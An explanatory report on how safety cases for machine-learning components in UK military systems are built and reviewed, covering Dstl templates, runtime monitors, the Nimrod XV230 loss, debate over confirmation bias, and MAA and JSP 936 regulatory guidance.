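*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a report for Dstl by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, sets out how to argue that such a system is safe. It covers two uses, a driverless vehicle carrying equipment over fairly easy ground and a surveillance drone, and excludes systems that fight. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, meaning that the duty holders can sign it off under defence policy such as 00-56.

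Of the five templates, one argues that the safety requirements are well defined, complete and valid, and another that the hazard analysis is adequate. The other three cover the monitor, a learned sensor, and changes after the system enters service. The templates use the Claims, Arguments, and Evidence notation. When an argument breaks a claim into parts, a "side claim" has to justify why the parts together make up the whole claim.

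#### The monitor argument

The monitor template divides the claim that the combined system is safe into three parts: the sensor has certain properties, the guards detect when the system is leaving its permitted region, and the recovery action brings it back in time. Most of the argument depends on the side claim, which has to show that these three parts together are enough to make the system safe. For the helicopter, the side claim would include the argument that the thermal camera and the network don't fail on the same people too often.

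Before building a safety monitor, the designers have to check whether there is a region that is safe and large enough for the system to be useful, and that they can describe in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component. They can do this for a region defined by height above the ground, but probably not for the set of pictures in which the network recognises people correctly.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard:

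- An **environment guard** looks for conditions in which the learned component is known to perform badly, such as darkness.
- A **health guard** looks for signs that the component is struggling with a particular input. It might alter the most influential parts of a picture 100 times and count how often the answer stays the same. If "clear" survives only 60 of the changes, the guard shouldn't trust it.
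- A **behaviour guard** checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds, such as a maximum speed.

In the paper's main example, the guards contain no machine learning, so that engineers can verify them. This is hard to reconcile with some of the techniques the paper discusses for detecting unfamiliar surroundings, which do rely on machine learning. In one, the network learns to report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 along with its prediction *P*. During training, engineers score it on *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *T* is the right answer, so a lower *c* moves the scored answer closer to the truth. A penalty stops the network from reporting low confidence on everything. But *c* is not a probability, so testers have to find a safe threshold for it by experiment, and find it again whenever the model changes. Producing safety evidence for a guard of this kind is difficult in much the same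 way as for the network itself.

#### Recording reasons for doubt

The most distinctive part of the templates is their treatment of "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. Some defeaters contradict the claim, such as a flight test in which the monitor missed a casualty. Others only weaken the grounds for believing it, such as discovering that all the flight tests took place on cool days.

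The team collected defeaters at two workshops in 2020 with people from the Ministry, Dstl and industry. In a safety case, the supplier draws each one on the diagram next to the claim it threatens. If new evidence answers the doubt, the supplier turns it into an ordinary supporting claim. If the evidence isn't good enough, the doubt stays visible. Some of the team's doubts about monitors, applied to the helicopter, are:

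| Reason for doubt | On the helicopter | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor and guard are not different enough | Dust affects both cameras | Use a different kind of input, or justify a level of dependence and allow for it |
| An overzealous guard makes the whole system less safe | Repeated refusals leave it hovering under fire | Analyse the trade-off between missed people and false alarms |
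| The system can leave its permitted region undetected | Nobody recognises an unfamiliar kind of ground | Define the operating limits better, test more, restrict use |
| The guard is too slow | The thermal check finishes after the descent begins | Simplify the guard |

Recording doubts in this way makes it harder for a supplier to leave out an awkward one, but it doesn't settle how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic and expect most projects to rely on judgement. Several of their suggested responses are to test more or improve the guard, which is reasonable advice but leaves the hard work to the supplier.

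Nobody had tried the templates on a real system either when the team finished them in February 2021. Reviewers had received them well, and the next step was to apply them to a specific autonomous vehicle. Until somebody does that, they are mainly useful as a thorough set of questions.

### When the learned component changes

The template for changes in service requires the supplier to show that everyone concerned has agreed suitable changes, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation can handle future changes. After retraining, the supplier repeats tests to show that the new version performs at least as well as the old one. If it releases the new version to a few vehicles first, it also has to consider how the old and new versions will behave around each other. Not updating can also be dangerous if the current version has a serious flaw.

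One defeater in this template is that changes may come too often for any such process to keep up with. The suggested response is to put the learned component behind a monitor, which is the obvious answer for an adaptive system, but there is evidence that it can fail.

Terrosi and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a car in a simulator and saved it at five stages. A conventional monitor used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and brake. They ran every version through 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the trips to see which crashes it would have prevented. These are the results for two of the versions in heavy traffic:

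| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training made the network safer but the car as a whole more dangerous. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. An assessor who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over four traffic conditions.

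The simulated car drove very badly, so the figures don't measure how common the effect is in mature products. The monitor also had an advantage in the experiment, since its false alarms couldn't cause accidents. But the experiment shows that a supplier can't assume the effect is absent.

In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), Guan, Zhang and colleagues found a milder version with a simulated robot arm that puts a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model classified each attempt as a success or failure from camera images. Training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent. In one common failure, the robot never lets go of the cube. The model missed 31.1 per cent of these failures before training and 50.0 per cent after, when a larger share of them happened below the rim of the tray, where the camera couldn't see the gap under the cube. Even so, undetected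 failures of this kind fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts, because the robot failed much less often.

The comparison group's result is more worrying for adaptive systems. When Guan and colleagues retrained the robot's controller on all its attempts, good and bad, its success rate stayed at about 67 per cent but the judge's miss rate rose to 41.4 per cent. A supplier that checked only the robot's performance would not have noticed that the judge was missing more failures.

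How much retraining matters for the helicopter depends on what its network controls. If the network only labels pictures, retraining it doesn't change which people the thermal camera has to find, so the monitor's own rate of one miss in 1,000 still holds. The supplier loses only the additional protection it had claimed from using the network and monitor together. If the network also chooses landing sites, it might learn to choose warm, sheltered ground where the thermal camera works badly, which would make the monitor's own rate out of date too. An adaptive system that retrained every night would need new measurements of the network and monitor together every day to satisfy the objective on adaptive behaviour in 00-55.

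The exception is again a limit that holds for any command. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let a neural controller keep learning in service while a safety switch guarded it. Their examples were a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas. A helicopter's network could learn in the same way behind the monitor that takes over at 26 metres, because the helicopter's 6-metre stopping distance doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

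## How safety cases have failed and how they are checked

The accountable person relies on someone having critically read whatever mixture of tests, monitors and argument the supplier offers. The Ministry of Defence learned what can happen when nobody does this from a case involving an aircraft that didn't use machine learning.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and run into a bay in the lower fuselage, where a pipe carrying very hot air ignited it.

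The danger predated the safety case by many years. Engineers had installed the pipe in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that drew on it in about 1979, and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, which should have revealed the danger of this combination. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

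The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes what was wrong with the result:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the pipework had none |
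| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, aircraft on operations had about one leak a fortnight |
| No mention of fuel entering the bay from a nearby valve | Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and seep back into the fuselage |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected several of these entries. But in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at the fleet's base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

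### Why the reviewers missed it

The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames all three organisations. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was left.

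The Ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. The team later classified H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that people in all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

The safety case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, but all three failed because they shared an assumption. The fleet's 30 years of service were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The aircraft were ageing and the RAF had flown them much harder since the late 1990s, so the earlier flights did not represent the later ones.

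Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases generally, not just the Nimrod's, were too long, that consultants wrote them in back offices, and that auditors checked the process rather than the substance. He had seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long. He wanted the forces to bring the work in-house, involve front-line crews and call the results "risk cases", because the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

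The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) made 84 recommendations. According to a statement that December, the Ministry accepted 80 of them, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name for safety cases did not replace the old one, and in both 00-56 and the Military Aviation Authority's manual, a safety case is still an argument that a system "is safe".

Bringing the work in-house would be difficult for a learned component because the supplier usually has the training data and the people who understand it. Involving the crews would be easier and probably more valuable. An army medic, for example, would think of a casualty under a blanket, which might never occur to the helicopter's supplier.

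### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to make such an argument tend to look for facts that support it and explain away the others, a tendency called confirmation bias. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson adds that one can always argue that a system is safe.

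The wording of a task can affect which evidence engineers look for. Engineers asked to show that the helicopter's detector finds soldiers in camouflage might collect its good results, but if they were asked to find a soldier it misses, they might take the camera to a wood at dusk.

Leveson (2014) prefers a required process and argued in *NYTimes*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that following one is not subject to confirmation bias because the developer doesn't choose what information to give the regulator. This is an advantage when the process suits the product. But the developer of the nine-parameter network could follow the coverage rules in DO-178C honestly and learn nothing about people lying on the taxiway.

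Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop the safety case regime for North Sea oil at the Health and Safety Executive, defended safety cases in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review with the same title as Leveson's paper. He agreed that the people who write safety cases may be biased, but thought that Leveson had neglected the regulator. British and Australian offshore regulators strongly emphasise challenging safety cases because of this possible bias. Wilkinson added that prescriptive rules also rest on an argument, which is that anyone who follows them will be safe.

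*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) argues that the committee behind DO-178C must have had reasons to think its objectives were sufficient, but didn't publish them as an argument. Experience supports the committee's judgement. Rushby reports that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. That experience may not apply to a new kind of system, so somebody has to write the reasons down. Rushby agrees that reviewers need ways to counter confirmation bias. Nearly every safety case also relies on evidence that supports its conclusion without proving it, and there is no generally accepted method for judging such an argument.

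Tim Kelly of the University of York identified part of the problem before Leveson's paper appeared. In a 2008 article, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises, he described seven safety case traps. One is to write the safety case after the design is finished, when the supplier can only make excuses for it. Another is an imbalance of skills, in which organisations recognise that writing a safety case takes skill but often overlook the skill needed to criticise one.

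Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the same mailing list, describes confirmation bias in its original sense, in which a person believes something, acts on it, experiences the world as if it were true, and ends up believing it more. Ladkin suspected that this applied to system safety much less than people had suggested. It fits the Nimrod rather well, though, because people believed the aircraft was safe, flew it, came home, and believed it more. They had been doing so for decades before anyone requested a safety case, so the request can't have created the belief. The safety case failed because nobody used it to test that belief.

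Researchers who favour safety cases now take the objection seriously. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), written at York, where much of the method originated, calls it credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. If that is right, better instructions for authors will not be enough, and most of the protection has to come from readers whose incentives differ from the authors'.

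### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Leveson's slides describe the evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases as almost non-existent. Leveson's 2011 paper also stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that the paper gave no source and that published North Sea figures did not support the claim. But the figures Wilkinson cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after its introduction.

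Both agree that there are few rigorous studies. The main one Wilkinson discusses is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before preparing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings are encouraging, but they concern perceived benefits and intermediate steps, not accident numbers.

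Better data would be hard to obtain. Suppose an air force can expect one accident like the loss of XV230 every ten years, and that good safety cases would halve the rate. The chance of no such accident in a decade would be 37 per cent without safety cases and 61 per cent with them. An accident-free decade would therefore be weak evidence that safety cases work, and new aircraft, better maintenance or fewer flights could also explain it. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that they do not correlate with major accidents.

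Habli and colleagues consider it mostly unknown whether safety activities in general are effective, and this applies to safety cases much as it does to assurance levels. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and recommend a modest role for safety cases in healthcare, with hospitals using them to set out risks rather than to demonstrate to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

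### Better questions for reviewers

The duty in 00-56 to look for counter-evidence addresses Leveson's objection most directly, because it requires a search for failures. There was plenty of such evidence on the Nimrod. Crews had reported leaks for years, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

Independent audit helps only if the auditor examines the product. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled a former railway inspector telling the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor could make the same mistake with the helicopter by confirming that the supplier had 50 pictures of every required combination but not opening any of them.

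The Military Aviation Authority now spreads the checking over the life of an aircraft. It reviews a safety case strategy early in the project and a fuller report before the main investment decision. It then reviews the live safety case before accepting it, and the operator reports on the case every year in service. The early reviews should make Kelly's trap of the late safety case easier to avoid. The manual also provides questions for each stage, including:

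- Does the current or planned use differ from the intended use?
- Which safeguards are weak, and why is it acceptable to rely on them?
- Do safety reports from service support the assumptions about how well the safeguards work?
- How will somebody independent evaluate the supplier's data?

The first question would reveal that the forces had started using the helicopter to collect casualties. The third would have exposed the Nimrod's estimate of one leak in a million hours. The questions are good, but a reviewer still has to recognise a bad answer, and the manual gives little help in recognising bad answers about training data.

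### A doubt about training data

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes the review more disciplined. As in Adelard's templates for Dstl, anyone can record a doubt against a particular claim. The supplier then has to answer it, change the system or the claim, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to leave no known doubt that could change the decision. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should also logically imply the larger one, so that most of the uncertainty lies in the evidence. This is meant to reduce the problem Rushby identified in 2015.

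Suppose the helicopter's supplier makes this claim:

> The training pictures of people in camouflage represent the troops the helicopter will meet.

It has 10,800 such pictures, 50 for each required combination of conditions. A reviewer notices that everyone in them is wearing the same British uniform and records a doubt, because the helicopter will also supply allied troops, whose uniforms have different patterns.

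The supplier replies that the model detected 99.9 per cent of people in camouflage in its internal tests. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge this evidence by how well it distinguishes between the claim being true and the claim being false. One way to measure this is a ratio:

probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

The internal test pictures show the same British uniform, so the model would be about as likely to score well whether or not it could recognise allied troops. If the probability of a good score is 95 per cent in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence of whether the model can recognise allied troops. Adding ten thousand more pictures of the same uniform would not change this.

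A useful test would use new pictures of volunteers in the allied uniforms, taken by an independent team at other sites. Suppose experts think the model would have a 90 per cent chance of passing if the claim were true, but only a 5 per cent chance if the uniform mattered. A pass would then be 18 times as likely if the claim were true, which is fairly strong evidence. By the 3/*p* rule, the team would need about 3,000 pictures that were different enough from each other, without a miss, to support the limit of one in 1,000.

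If the model passes, the supplier records the result beside the doubt. If it fails, the supplier can add allied uniforms to the training data, retrain the model and verify it again. Or it can narrow the claim to British troops, but the accountable person would then have to restrict the helicopter's use. Another reviewer might then challenge the new test because all the volunteers were standing up.

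This is a clear improvement on a claim with a number attached. It makes the experts' estimates visible, although it doesn't make them right, and it works only if somebody raises the doubts and somebody acts on them. BAE Systems' own reports listed H73 as open, but the people who signed off the safety case either didn't read the reports or didn't respond to them.

### Harder for learned components

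A reviewer of the Nimrod safety case could have inspected the aircraft for the fire suppression system, but inspecting a detector's parameters would not show whether it recognises allied uniforms. The detector's reviewer needs to understand machine learning, safety engineering and the places where the helicopter lands, and few people know all three subjects well. One consultancy, Adelard, wrote both the templates for Dstl and the main studies of machine learning for the nuclear regulator, which suggests that there are few specialists.

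Qualified reviewers may still disagree about the evidence, as Bloomfield and colleagues do with Paterson and colleagues over proofs of robustness. One reviewer could accept a safety case that another would reject, without either making an obvious mistake. Reviewers of conventional flight software can settle many such disagreements by looking at what earlier projects did, but there is no settled practice for a detector that decides whether a helicopter may land.

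Britain's nuclear industry has the same difficulty, despite long experience of safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes the lessons of the Nimrod in its guidance to inspectors. For software in safety systems, ONR expects independent checks of the finished product as well as evidence of excellent development. These checks are a good defence against the kind of sign-off the Nimrod received, provided the checkers have suitable methods.

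Adelard's first study, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), found that ONR's principles were strong but that the guidance needed interpretation and further reasoning to be applied meaningfully to machine learning. Methods for validating learned systems were still under development. The study recommended that ONR help industry build its skills.

Five years later, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) still describes the technology as relatively immature. Incomplete specifications and opaque models make hazard analysis very difficult and limit what testing can achieve. The report mostly assumes fixed models. The supplier of a system that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases.

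Adelard therefore recommends starting with the whole system, including its operators, and looking for uses in which the plant can tolerate uncertainty about the learned component. In a 2023 trial funded by the regulator and industry, Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases, which identified aspects of the trial systems that were hard to assure.

Many of the proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where Adelard thinks the output may be easier to verify. An engineer can check a recommended maintenance date before anybody relies on it, while the helicopter's crew on the ground would have about five seconds to do so.

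## What UK defence regulators accept

In October 2025 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) issued a regulatory notice giving its current advice on gaining approval for military air systems that contain AI. The advice covers safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The MAA's official list, *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), last updated on 25 August 2026, still includes the notice and shows no replacement. Such notices are not regulatory requirements, but few applicants are likely to ignore the advice, because they would still need approval under the regulations.

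The Authority treats AI as one more way of developing a system. Whatever the method, the system has to reach the required level of assurance, which depends on the type and quantity of the evidence. The Authority doesn't specify how much evidence a learned component needs. It thinks nobody can yet prescribe a solution to the problem of low-level requirements without also designing the rest of the system to limit harm. Because the risks are hard to quantify, it wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any estimate.

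### Agreeing the approach first

For a certified aircraft, the applicant raises a military certification review item, a formal step in which it proposes how to assure the AI and seeks the Authority's agreement. A similar procedure for military air traffic equipment would apply to a virtual "co-controller" that helps detect conflicts between aircraft.

Some uncrewed aircraft don't need certification. For these, the Authority recommends early discussion and adjusts its scrutiny to the aircraft's technical characteristics, its intended use and the danger to other personnel and the public. If the uncrewed helicopter were in this group, it would probably receive less scrutiny for carrying stores across an empty range than for landing among troops.

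Early agreement keeps a supplier from spending two years on the wrong kind of evidence, but doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be good enough. The Authority suggests four sources of guidance for the proposal: EASA's work on AI, AMLAS, the joint civil standard (then still a draft), and the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives. It doesn't rank them or identify any part of them as sufficient.

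The Authority prefers fixed models in a defined operating domain, backed by conventional monitors, but it doesn't rule out adaptive systems. For uncrewed aircraft without certification, it expects a safety-related adaptive system to leave an assurance deficit. The applicant may have to cover that deficit with a safety net, a manual override, a kill switch or limits on how the forces use the aircraft. With such measures, an uncrewed helicopter that retrained itself every night might be acceptable over an empty range.

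### At least as good as what it replaces

Applicants must define performance targets for the AI and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. If the AI replaces older software or a person, applicants must also consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, applicants may be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning that it performs no worse overall.

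Suppose that soldiers on the ground currently check the helicopter's landing area and radio the all-clear. With invented figures for 10,000 approaches when somebody is there, the comparison might be:

| Person in the landing area | Approaches | Missed by soldiers | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 9,500 | 19 | 5 |
| Under a blanket | 500 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 20 | 15 |

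The detector is better than the soldiers overall, but it misses casualties under blankets ten times as often. An accountable person might reasonably reject that trade-off, or ask the soldiers to keep checking whenever there are casualties. The detector would also fail the helicopter's original requirement of no more than one miss in 1,000, even though it does better than the soldiers it replaces, so applicants have to reconsider the old target before they use it.

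To make the comparison, a supplier would also need to know how often the soldiers make mistakes. That would require reliable records of thousands of approaches, which probably don't exist. Dong and colleagues expected the same difficulty when they considered using human divers as the standard for their underwater vehicle.

### When no standard fits

An applicant may be unable to show compliance because there is no suitable AI standard or because the component is too unpredictable. Paragraph 13 of the Military Aviation Authority's notice still allows the applicant to explain in the safety case how the aircraft meets the fundamental regulatory principles. The applicant supports this explanation with trials, tests and analysis, and with arrangements to keep looking for counter-evidence in service.

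The Authority doesn't allow the applicant to rely on testing alone. It considers it infeasible to test an AI component in every foreseeable operating condition, as with other complex software, and calls such testing "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". The helicopter's supplier would therefore need to show development assurance even if it could present 30,000 flawless approaches.

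The usual development assurance does not work on trained parameters. Paragraph 8 of the notice suggests a possible substitute, in which applicants should take particular care to explain how hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements, the learning approach and verification together meet the intent of the high-level requirements. For the helicopter, that explanation could include who decided that the training pictures needed to show casualties, how many pictures the team then collected, and what the independent testers found.

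It is reasonable to ask for a record of how the team chose its sites, weather and people, as well as test results, because the record may show what the team overlooked. The Authority also wants applicants to acknowledge that the component may behave anomalously and to mitigate the consequences.

### What changed after 2024

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), the notice that this one replaced, was only two pages long.

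| | February 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Safety-critical systems with a direct influence on flight path, propulsion or safety features | Safety-related systems with an influence on them |
| View of AI | "Inherently non-deterministic" | Conceptually the same as any other development approach |
| Procedure | Early engagement | Formal review items for certified aircraft and air traffic equipment; early engagement for other uncrewed aircraft |
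| Design advice | Include fail-safe modes | Use fixed models, a defined operating domain and monitors |
| Evidence if no standard fits | Rigorous trials, testing and evaluation | Trials, testing, analysis and monitoring in service, but not as a substitute for development assurance |
| Future standards | Specific AI standards to follow | More guidance as needed |

The new description of AI is more accurate for fixed models, which normally give the same answer to the same input. The change on evidence probably matters more to suppliers. In 2024 a supplier could have concluded that enough trials would make up for the lack of a standard, but the 2025 notice rules that out.

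In 2024 the Military Aviation Authority was working with industry on what it called a comprehensive suite of standards, and it meant its existing principles to apply until specific AI standards arrived. The 2025 notice doesn't repeat that promise. In its 2026/27 work programme, the Authority expects its next work on AI and autonomy to produce advisory guidance "rather than specific Regulation" (Military Aviation Authority, 2026). Suppliers will therefore probably have to keep negotiating their approach for some time.

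The programme also includes investigations into "clearance with limited evidence", covering when such a clearance should expire and at what level it can be authorised for a whole system. The Military Aviation Authority doesn't link these clearances to AI, but they could matter to the first suppliers of learned components, who are likely to have little evidence.

### The Ministry's directive on AI

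The Authority's advice applies only to military aviation. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive usually called JSP 936, which applies to AI throughout defence, from weapons to personnel software. It binds the Ministry's own staff, who must pass its requirements on to suppliers.

JSP 936 doesn't replace 00-55 and 00-56. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to manage safety risks throughout the AI's life, including, where appropriate, by showing that they comply with both standards. It calls 00-55 the primary standard for software, but notes that 00-55 currently addresses only one kind of AI, machine learning. A safety-related system that uses another technique, such as rules written by experts, might need extra requirements.

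JSP 936 is most useful on tracing, where 00-56 calls for an alternative argument but doesn't specify its contents. If machine learning breaks the trace, the directive requires the project to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For the helicopter's detector, the high-level requirement might be to find any person near the touchdown point. The supplier would have to show that its data requirements cover people under blankets and that the training method can learn from those examples.

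Projects must also:

- analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, including failures in the data
- constrain the system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function
- demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the operating domain
- after an update, test the old behaviour as well as the new

If the Ministry of Defence buys a robot designed for civilian use, it must identify how the military operating domain differs from the civilian one and test for any loss of performance, which applies the concept of the military delta to data.

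In the directive, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A project must keep separate training, test and verification data, but the directive only recommends collecting the verification data separately, where possible. A team could therefore meet the requirement by photographing people for the helicopter in one series of sessions and dividing the pictures into three sets. The verification pictures would share any flaw in the training pictures, such as a lorry that is always in view.

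Some compulsory parts are also flexible. The Ministry describes the directive as an ideal end state because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A project that can't yet comply fully must understand the risk and plan how to comply later. This is sensible for research but would be a weak basis for letting a helicopter land among troops.

The Ministry's one firm limit is that projects must not adopt AI where "assurance risk" is too great. This risk comes from weaknesses in the assurance process itself, such as imprecise requirements and lost traceability. The directive sets no threshold, so somebody still has to judge each case. For AI components with major or higher risks, the project should also record why it chose AI over existing technology, and get agreement at the appropriate level. The helicopter's supplier, for example, would have to explain why the troops couldn't use a fence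 and a light beam instead.

Ethical approval is a separate process. The most serious ethical risks go to the Ministry of Defence's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each major defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees its governance of AI. According to the Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a review of these officers' first year, they don't test or certify systems. Their approval would not show that the helicopter's detector was safe enough.

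### Weapons and ships

Outside aviation, the arrangements depend more on the individual project. If a weapon contains a learned component, its independent evaluators must decide how the rigour required by the Ministry's code of practice should apply to data.

The Ministry of Defence also gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force. These projects go to its AI policy unit if their ethical risk is high enough to need a decision at the top of the department. This adds scrutiny of whether the forces should use the weapon, but the safety evaluators still need evidence that it works.

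A naval supplier can likewise propose its own approach, and Murali of Thales chose AMLAS for naval cameras. Letting suppliers do this may produce a better safety argument than a general rule would, because the people involved know the ship and the sea conditions.

Projects assessed case by case may not learn from each other. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, interviewed people from government and industry, some of whom reported that information stayed within separate parts of government and that organisations didn't know what their peers had already worked out. In aviation, one authority sees many proposals and can at least compare them.

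### Which systems have passed?

The aviation notice contains no example of a learned component that the Authority has accepted for a safety function. In JSP 936, the Ministry deliberately avoids listing compliant systems, reasoning that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so the same concept could comply in one project but not in another. That is a fair reason not to approve whole categories of system, but a supplier can't learn from either document which arguments have worked or how much evidence supported them.

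The trials that Karner and colleagues mention fall some way short of clearance. QinetiQ, which runs testing at 16 Ministry of Defence sites, was involved in what their paper calls Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft working with an autonomous one. A demonstration can take place under restrictions that would make no sense on operations, and the safety of an autonomous aircraft doesn't necessarily depend on a learned component.

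The altitude adviser that Collins Aerospace agreed with the US FAA is more informative because the type of evidence is public. But it is a civil product that only gives advice, so it offers little guidance on a detector that determines whether a helicopter can land without hitting someone.

### Who can judge the evidence?

All these arrangements require people in the Ministry who can recognise a weak argument about data. In its 2025 review, the Ministry of Defence identified the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge in all the senior officers' statements. It also reported that turning policy into usable guidance for particular applications was unfinished. The review is otherwise very positive about the Ministry's progress, which makes these admissions more credible.

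The 15 interviews by Karner and colleagues, held between August and October 2025, support this. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety and performance generally, but described its assurance of AI as "nascent". Several considered outside assessors essential because the Ministry lacked the skills and resources to do all the work itself. One hoped that government would eventually set the criteria and thresholds and check suppliers' evidence against them. That would give the helicopter's supplier a definite target, but government would first have to know what the threshold should be.

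PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 analysis by Cockburn and Farrow, who found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive. One is how to tell whether evidence and argument are adequate, which is also the main question that 00-55 and 00-56 leave open.

The Ministry has started to provide more practical help. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes a handbook from the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry's technical centre for AI, with checklists and templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations. A separate "system card" covers risks that arise when the model is built into a larger system. These documents would make an assessor's work easier, for example by stating that the helicopter model's training data included no casualties under blankets, but the assessor would still have to decide whether that omission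 mattered.

Contracts may prevent the assessor from getting the information at all. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that the Ministry's standard terms on intellectual property and technical data were not designed for training data or model parameters. JSP 936 says only that contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms. The Ministry had a similar problem with the software in the Chinook Mk3.

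Faster buying could make such omissions more likely. Since April 2026, software and AI have gone through a three-month procurement route, whereas contracts above £20 million previously took an average of six and a half years to award, according to CSIS. Much of that time was probably unnecessary, but the shorter route leaves less time to agree the safety evidence for a learned component, for which there may be no earlier agreement to copy. CSIS also wants the Ministry to make its AI Model Arena permanent. The arena tests suppliers' models in realistic and hostile conditions, but there is no defined process for using its results in monitoring after a system enters service.

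Defence leaders want to move faster still. In the Ministry of Defence's June 2026 letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the Defence Secretary and senior colleagues asked staff to "be bold" and announced a taskforce whose work includes swarms of uncrewed systems. They also plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Such tests could help buyers reject poor models early, but they would be less useful for clearing the helicopter, because its safety case has to cover particular landing sites, a particular camera and the dust beneath its rotor.
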